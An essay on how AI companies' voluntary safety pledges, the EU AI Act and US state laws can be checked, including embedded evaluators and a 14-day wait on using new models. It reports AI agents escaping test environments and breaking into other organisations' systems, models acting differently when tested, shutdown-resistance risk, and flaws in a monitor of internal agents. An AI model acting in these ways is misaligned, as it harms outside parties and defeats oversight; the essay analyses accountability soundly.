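Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations include much stronger protection against theft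 by governments, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

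Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they prefer that the company drop it openly rather than leave in place a promise it would not keep.

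That is a fair judgement if Anthropic was never going to pause. But a promise can have some force even when the company wants to escape it. Employees, journalists and customers could cite the old sentence to criticise Anthropic, and it is much harder to hold a company to a recommendation it makes to its whole industry.

Anthropic also removed a threshold at an uncomfortable time. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the company rewrote the policy, removing that threshold and keeping a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The platforms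 had likewise cut their lists of measures shortly before auditors were due to check them.

Despite the change, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it has since committed to a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports must assess the overall risk and cover some models that the company uses only internally, which the White House pledges do not require. Williams and Freund consider the reports a meaningful improvement, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

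Anthropic has also relaxed rules after failing to meet them. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that its tests in one area could not show the safety margin the policy required. It extended the deadline to six months, arguing that teams had been rushing, and replaced the fixed margin with a looser estimate. Anthropic may well be right that slower tests are better, but if a company changes each rule it fails to meet, its compliance record will look good regardless of its conduct.

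### What Google DeepMind added

Google DeepMind has mostly expanded its framework. In September 2025 it added "harmful manipulation" and the risk that a model might resist being shut down, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced the change for Google DeepMind, linked it to the company's work with outside experts. Five months earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion, which is much the same risk as harmful manipulation, from its own framework.

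Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, says the standard now covers insiders and well-funded non-state attackers such as criminal groups. The review considers the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

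### Promises that depend on rivals

In January 2025 TikTok agreed to keep some fact-checking measures only if signatories with similar services did the same. AI developers also worry that a company that is careful alone will fall behind its competitors, but they have written their conditions differently.

| Promise | What the company does by default | What changes it | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
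| TikTok, 2025 | Keeps the measures | Similar services do not commit to them | None stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Applies its full safeguards | A rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Keeps its existing safeguards and pursues its own goals | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic must then delay its models if necessary until its own safeguards are strong enough |

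OpenAI's condition is better than TikTok's because it sets a minimum that OpenAI must still meet, and the public would hear about any change. TikTok's condition would have let it drop its measures entirely.

Anthropic's condition works in the other direction, with the company starting from modest promises and accepting stricter ones if its rivals behave well. The weakness is that "all" of them must do so. If five rivals had a model able to automate top-level research and four of them had excellent safeguards, the fifth's carelessness would free Anthropic from its promise to match the other four or delay. If Anthropic also had no clear lead, neither of its promises to delay would apply. That situation seems likely in a close race. Anthropic would still have to make "a significant effort" to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost was similar, and it says it may pause in other circumstances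 too.

TikTok's condition is the easiest to check, because the platforms publish which measures they have accepted. A developer usually can't see how well a rival protects its models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply and will have to use its best judgement.

Google DeepMind has not gone as far. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, the company says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. Google DeepMind could use this statement to justify doing less later, but the statement does not specify when it would.

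### Announced changes and discovered ones

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy, with a log of the changes, no later than the day it takes effect. Readers may therefore get no warning of a change. The February 2026 rewrite, for example, took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. For the smaller updates that followed, Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit. The log entry for the rewrite is much less useful, because in it Anthropic only describes the new version as comprehensive and links to a blog post.

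The blog post stated the main change openly, but outside readers had to find some of the others. Williams and Freund, for example, noticed that nuclear and radiological risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation.

OpenAI's 2025 revision had a similar gap. Under the old framework, OpenAI was to test versions of a model it had further trained on a dangerous task, to see the worst a determined user could achieve. The new framework mentions such training only as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed this out after publication. He complained that the change was missing from the company's list of changes, which describes the new approach to testing as providing "more detail".

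A hidden retreat is more damaging than an announced one because people may keep relying on the old promise, believing that the company still runs a test it has given up. Anthropic's handling of its safety goals is a better model. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, with a target date of January 2027, was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported reaching it in October 2026. Keeping the original goals on record makes it harder for the company to pretend that they were always something else, though it still decides whether it has met them.

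The companies also make promises outside their frameworks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause goes beyond what the company's policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called the company's new steps voluntary and said he hoped "to formalize" them over time. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current. Until the pause is added to the policy, Anthropic can end it without recording a change to the policy.

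### An AI code written to fit a law

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how they could comply. The developers knew from the start that the Commission would enforce the legal duties behind the code. By contrast, the disinformation code was almost seven years old when it came under the DSA, and companies dropped many of their promises in the process.

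The Act's heaviest duties apply to models that could pose systemic risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could do so. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. To meet these duties under the AI code, a developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

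Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must show this in some other adequate way. The DSA puts less pressure on platforms that reject the disinformation code.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

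A company can reject a whole chapter of the AI code, but it cannot choose among the measures within a chapter, as platforms do with the disinformation code. This prevents companies from gradually dropping individual measures, which shortened the platforms' lists by 31%. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the AI code, whereas the signatories of the disinformation code wrote their own. Developers still commented on several drafts of the AI code, so some of their resistance may have come during drafting, when it was harder for the public to see.

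For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. The main duties in all three apply to large developers of the most capable models.

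| Law | In force | Main duties | Can officials demand stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | Not if the company follows its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The law sets no acceptable level of risk |
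| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Audits may expose weak safeguards |

SB 53 requires large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other subjects, their thresholds for dangerous abilities, their safeguards, their security and the risks of using models internally. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for these companies.

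Under California's law, developers still write most of the standard they are held to. A developer that promises to test every new model for whether it could help someone build biological weapons, and then skips one, has broken the law. If it had first changed its framework to promise tests for only some models, and published the new text and its reasons within 30 days, it would probably have complied. The law is effective against developers that break their commitments, but it does much less to prevent those commitments from being too weak.

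The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have found a company's framework too weak even if the company had followed it completely. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without the ban. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers before the law takes effect.

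Illinois adds independent audits, which are missing from both. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, they will face the problem that platform auditors had with vague promises such as "further bolster policies". They will also need enough independence from the companies to say when a promise is too vague to audit.

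The duty to report incidents depends less on what a company has promised, because the law defines which events count. But the definitions can be narrow. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If a model broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the break-in might not count unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

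### The agents that left their tests

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from test environments during security evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published information about what had happened. The AI Office considered it insufficient and sent them formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies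 as probes loom* that the Commission was studying the answers. Formal cases could open that month, although Faisal says the decision may slip to January.

The AI Office is already in a stronger position than the broadcasting regulators of 2019, because platforms could give those regulators generic answers without penalty. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if it never proves that the developer mishandled the risk.

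*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents themselves. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. On one reading, an accident during a test of an unreleased model falls outside the law, however serious.

There are two good replies to the companies' argument. First, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on other organisations' live systems, although neither company intended such a test. Second, the Act's duties on risk and security still apply to a model already on the market, so the answer may differ between models. If the companies win the argument, the Commission will have little power over models while only their developers can see what they do.

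In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the company's framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its framework had been ambiguous. The framework mentions such independence when it explains the risk but not in the line that requires the safeguards, and a company that benefits from this kind of ambiguity has little reason to remove it.

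### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

The platforms' withdrawals suggest that fear of enforcement leads companies to drop voluntary commitments. The evidence from AI developers is more mixed. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and dropped its limit on remaining risk in April 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before the EU published its code. Anthropic's timing fits the explanation better, since it dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But it already had a separate document for its legal duties, and it blamed competition and the lack of strong regulation. Competition explains the AI developers' retreats better than fear of enforcement does.

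In some respects the law made OpenAI promise more. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It includes harmful manipulation, one of four risks that the EU's code requires developers to consider. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework a year earlier. The new framework also covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the voluntary one sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

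However, a law can make a company cover a subject without making it say anything definite. OpenAI, for example, calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no levels for the risk, and prefers to watch how people use a model after release.

More worryingly, companies now keep two sets of promises, one voluntary and one legal. OpenAI's two frameworks describe dangerous abilities in nearly the same way, but the voluntary one requires a halt in development at the Critical level, while the legal one allows OpenAI to approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic has also moved its legal duties into a separate compliance document. A company can therefore make its strongest promises in the voluntary document, which regulators have less power to enforce.

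Companies have an innocent reason to keep the voluntary framework separate from the legal one. Regulators need stable documents with legal definitions, while researchers want to revise their methods often. If every ambitious goal became enforceable, lawyers would advise companies to set fewer of them. SB 53 also limits how far the two documents can differ, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary framework while ignoring it could still violate the law, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

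The most useful protection against companies weakening their pledges is a duty that applies regardless of what they pledge. The EU's power to order stronger safeguards is the clearest example. The state laws have weaker versions, such as the list of subjects a framework must cover and the duty to report incidents. Requiring a company to publish its reasons for a change also helps a little, as it did when LinkedIn's reasons for leaving the fact-checking measures contradicted its own risk assessment.

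Companies can also try to change the laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was unsure it would be better than passing nothing. A single federal standard could improve on state law if it let officials reject weak safeguards, which California's law does not. If it only required another framework, it might end the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

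## What it would take to verify an AI pledge

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that whenever the company finishes a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The promise looks easy to check. Its aim is to slow a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

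Unlike most AI pledges, this one contains a number, 14 days. An auditor would still struggle to verify it, because it is unclear when that period starts, which models the pledge covers and which research it forbids.

### Rewriting the 14-day wait

Developers first pretrain a model, a long stage that gives it general knowledge, and then make it useful with further rounds of training. Suppose, with invented dates, that Anthropic finishes pretraining on 1 March 2027, finishes the later rounds on 12 April, and lets its capabilities researchers use the model from 16 April. If the two-week wait starts when pretraining ends, it is over by 15 March, and Anthropic has kept its promise without changing its plans. But if it starts after the later rounds, it lasts until 26 April, and Anthropic has broken the promise by ten days.

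The promise also doesn't cover the copies that developers save as they train a model, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished one. Read literally, the promise would let researchers use a copy on 11 April but forbid them to use the finished model two days later. The ban should therefore begin with the first saved copy and end 14 days after the last round of training. Anthropic would lose little from this change, since the earliest copies are too weak to help much.

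The "frontier" could mean the whole industry's or Anthropic's own. If it means the industry's and OpenAI already had a better model, Anthropic could argue that its newest model had not advanced the frontier. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the promise as covering Anthropic's most advanced models. That is a sensible reading, but a slightly different promise. Comparing each model with Anthropic's own previous best would be simplest.

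Anthropic's index of benchmark scores could be used for this comparison. But the benchmarks in it are increasingly saturated, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the index may miss real improvements. Any large new training run should therefore count automatically. Small upgrades should also count once they add up to a large one.

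"Research aimed at improving the capabilities" is the hardest phrase to define, because it depends on what the researchers intend. Amodei gives examples of mundane uses of AI inside AI companies, such as writing code to filter data and making the mathematical operations on chips more efficient. Either could improve the next model, and so could some safety research. An auditor can check which teams and computers had access to a model, but not what the researchers intended. Anthropic could list the few projects allowed to use a new model during the wait, mainly safety tests, and block all the others.

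The same method can be applied to a much vaguer promise, the one the White House signatories made in 2023 to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. A company could keep that promise with even a small security purchase. The table gives a possible rewrite of both promises, with invented thresholds.

| Layer | 14-day wait | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Only listed safety projects may use a covered model until 14 days after training ends | No employee can copy the weights out alone; outside testers try to steal a dummy file twice a year |
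| Defined terms | Covered model: any large new training run, or a clear gain over the last model that went through a wait | Weights: any saved copy of a covered model, including backups |
| Records | Training logs; a log of every internal request, with the project and time | Access logs; the testers' full reports; dates of repairs |
| Published figure | Start and end dates; number of requests from projects not on the list | Number of people with access; share of serious flaws repaired within 30 days |
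| Inspector | An outside evaluator who chooses which logs to examine | A security firm, with a government agency receiving the full report |
| Failure | Any unlisted use that the company did not report within a week, or missing logs | A skipped test, or a serious flaw still open after 30 days |

When EY audited Google, it allowed an error rate of up to 5%, which would be far too high for this pledge. Suppose Anthropic's staff sent 200,000 requests to a new model during the wait and 40 of them came from a capabilities team. The error rate would be only 0.02%, but those 40 requests could have launched an experiment that shaped the next model. Missing logs should also count as failure, because otherwise a company could do better in the audit by keeping worse records.

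A successful theft of the dummy file should not by itself count as a breach of the security promise, because counting it would give the company a reason to hire testers who don't try hard.

Rewriting the security promise also adds substance to it. The White House text sets no level of security, so someone has to decide which thieves a company must be able to stop. The signatories could reasonably object that they never agreed to these additions.

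A developer should also declare a large training run before it begins, so that it can't decide afterwards that an inconvenient model didn't count. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what developers could disclose at that stage, including the capability they expect, how they will monitor risks, and the location and computing power of the machines. Some of this should go only to a government, but the expected capability and start date would be enough for the 14-day wait.

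Publishing testing dates should do no harm, and some companies already do it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* uses system cards to work out how long outsiders had to test each model. For o1-preview in 2024, OpenAI reported that METR received the model on 3 September and that all evaluations ended on 9 September. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported only that outside testers had access from early March to late June, so the paper's figure of about two and a half months of access before launch is an inference.

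Anthropic has also promised to update the public version of Claude's Constitution, its document on how its models should behave, within 90 days of "relevant" deployments of models trained on a new version. These include internal deployments, which outsiders can't see. Unless Anthropic published the deployment date, nobody outside the company could tell when the 90 days had run out.

### A kept promise may not achieve much

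Even perfect records of the 14-day wait would not show whether it slowed AI development, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

Gould and Bostock used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026) reports the group's own estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It estimates that repeating the wait with each new AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These figures are not independent of Gould and Bostock's, and Lifland stresses their high uncertainty.

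Häggström reached a similarly small number. If Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. He considers that hopelessly inadequate and wants the company to stop. Lifland also wants much more but thinks it is useful for Anthropic to practise the technique, which seems right for an experiment. The practice would be much more useful if Anthropic published what it learned, such as how often staff asked for exceptions and how much the wait delayed their work.

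### Evaluators inside the companies

The logs for a 14-day wait would be stored on Anthropic's computers, so an outsider would need access to the company's systems to read them. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

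Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

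OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Each OpenAI assessor works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls, or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

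This is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but OpenAI was measuring itself against the accord, which is a weaker promise than Altman's.

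On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions could also leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo had at least secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might mistake a failure to find problems for evidence that there were none.

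Compared with the people who check platforms, these evaluators see a great deal but have little legal protection:

| Who checks | What they can see | Who controls publication | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | The assessors, subject to redactions and delays | The pilots expire after four months and six weeks |
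| Auditors of very large platforms | Internal records relevant to the audit | The platform must publish the audit | The platform can change auditors but cannot skip the audit |
| Researchers with vetted access under the DSA | The data a regulator has approved | The researchers | The regulator |

Platforms can also cut confidential material from the audits they publish, but Article 42 of the DSA requires them to send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, along with their reasons for the cuts. This is a good model for AI because it lets companies keep confidential material from the public while regulators can still see it.

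### What METR could and could not tell the public

METR has already tested these arrangements at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

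METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety argument, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. Because readers can't see most of this evidence, they have to trust METR's judgement on the central finding.

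For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, which covers only narrow categories. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The next few reports should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much a company will remove from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review, was published two weeks earlier under worse terms. Anthropic could veto the whole review, but it made no redactions. However, that review relied only on the company's internal risk report, while the later team saw research data. An evaluator who sees more confidential material will probably have more to leave out, so a heavily redacted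 report may be a sign of good access.

Midway through the longer assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject. Anyone verifying the 14-day wait would have to distinguish capabilities work from safety work in much the same way, so the company would need to allow this sort of check.

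METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviews can also lead a company to change what it says about itself. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of an earlier risk report and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers could compare the two, which is more useful than seeing only the version both sides could accept.

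Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke its authority. Under accounting standards, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to step aside. METR's disclosures support part of this argument. One member of its team inside Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

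Anthropic's only payment to METR for the assessment was free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR therefore has no fee to lose, unlike the firm that X replaced after a critical audit. But it could lose its access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might lead to that. Losing access may be nearly as bad for an evaluator as losing a client.

Bigger firms would solve the staffing problem but bring other interests. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. A levy on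 all developers, paid to a public body that chose the evaluators, would remove much of the problem.

### Where the platform comparison weakens

Fake likes are common enough for researchers to work out what share each platform removes. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare to measure this way, and a clean test record doesn't rule out a low failure rate. Suppose an AI agent behaves well on all 1,000 risky tasks in an evaluation. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.997^1000), so the evaluator cannot rule out a rate of nearly 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a million such tasks, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures, and one might be enough to cause a disaster.

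AI models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, as Apollo Research and OpenAI have found. Campaigners suspected that platforms did the same during the official hate speech tests. Unannounced tests can deal with that problem for platforms, but a model may recognise a test from the wording of the task, even if the timing is a surprise. Examining how models behave in a company's daily work should help, and Apollo's pilot includes this.

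A promise about the company's own conduct avoids much of this difficulty. To check the 14-day wait, an evaluator needs to know who used the model and when, not how the model behaves. Ordinary auditing can verify this kind of promise, although keeping it doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

Comparison is harder when there are few developers. TikTok's suspiciously low figure for fake accounts stood out because Meta had published one too, but if only two or three companies can build a certain kind of model, there may be nothing to compare. Assessing several companies in the same exercise helps a little. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted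 otherwise. But any blind spot of METR's will affect the results for all four.

Other things are easier to check in AI than on platforms. A developer trains only a few large models a year, each using enormous computing power, so listing them is much easier than counting billions of posts. Public releases have dates. A developer can also keep a frozen copy of a model, and another team can repeat the same test on it a year later. Nobody can repeat a test on a TikTok feed from last October, because the feed depended on the posts and users at the time.

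EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially useful after a company claims to have fixed something. During a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Repeating the same attacks would be a good way to check whether the patches work.

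### The case for voluntary pledges

A company can make a promise much faster than a legislature can pass a law. Anthropic could adopt its 14-day wait as soon as it chose, while the disinformation code took almost seven years to come under the DSA. Speed matters more in AI, because a rule written for this year's models may be outdated by the time it takes effect.

It is also too early to set some of the rules, because nobody has good evidence on whether 14 days is long enough or which kinds of research the wait should cover. If a law set the wrong definition, companies might comply with it for years to little purpose. A voluntary trial can produce the evidence first, if the company records what happens.

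Voluntary pledges also encourage candour, because a company's lawyers will let it admit more when an admission can't lead to a fine. Anthropic admitted missing one of its own testing deadlines, and it might have disclosed less if it had faced a penalty for each late day. Regulators can make penalties less of a deterrent to candour by punishing concealment much more heavily than a breach the company reports itself.

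Amodei believes that good practices spread through competition, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in, which could mislead rivals about its importance. He also doubts that the strategy is worth it if the best company's practices are still inadequate, since Anthropic also pushes others to build powerful AI faster.

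The embedded evaluators are a fair test of Amodei's theory, and the result is mixed. Altman matched the promise within a day, which supports the idea that companies copy each other, but OpenAI then delivered a narrower version. A rival gets most of the good publicity when it makes the promise, and outsiders need months to discover how much of it the rival kept. Competition will therefore work better on practices that people can compare quickly.

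Competition also gives companies little reason to make promises that would set them back against rivals. Amodei would like a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, but Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt one without assurance that OpenAI and others will do the same. The longer wait would matter more, since Lifland's group estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but it is also the hardest for a company to adopt alone. Anthropic itself now argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need to play a larger part.

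The platforms' withdrawals in 2025 are another reason for caution, since companies dropped voluntary measures just before auditors could check them. But making every AI promise compulsory would probably produce fewer and vaguer promises. It would be better to let companies choose experiments such as the 14-day wait, but require them to make any public promise checkable. They would have to define its terms, keep the logs, let an evaluator they can't dismiss read them, and publish their reasons if they end the promise early. Anthropic could still decide that 14 days was the wrong length, but it couldn't quietly change when the wait had started.
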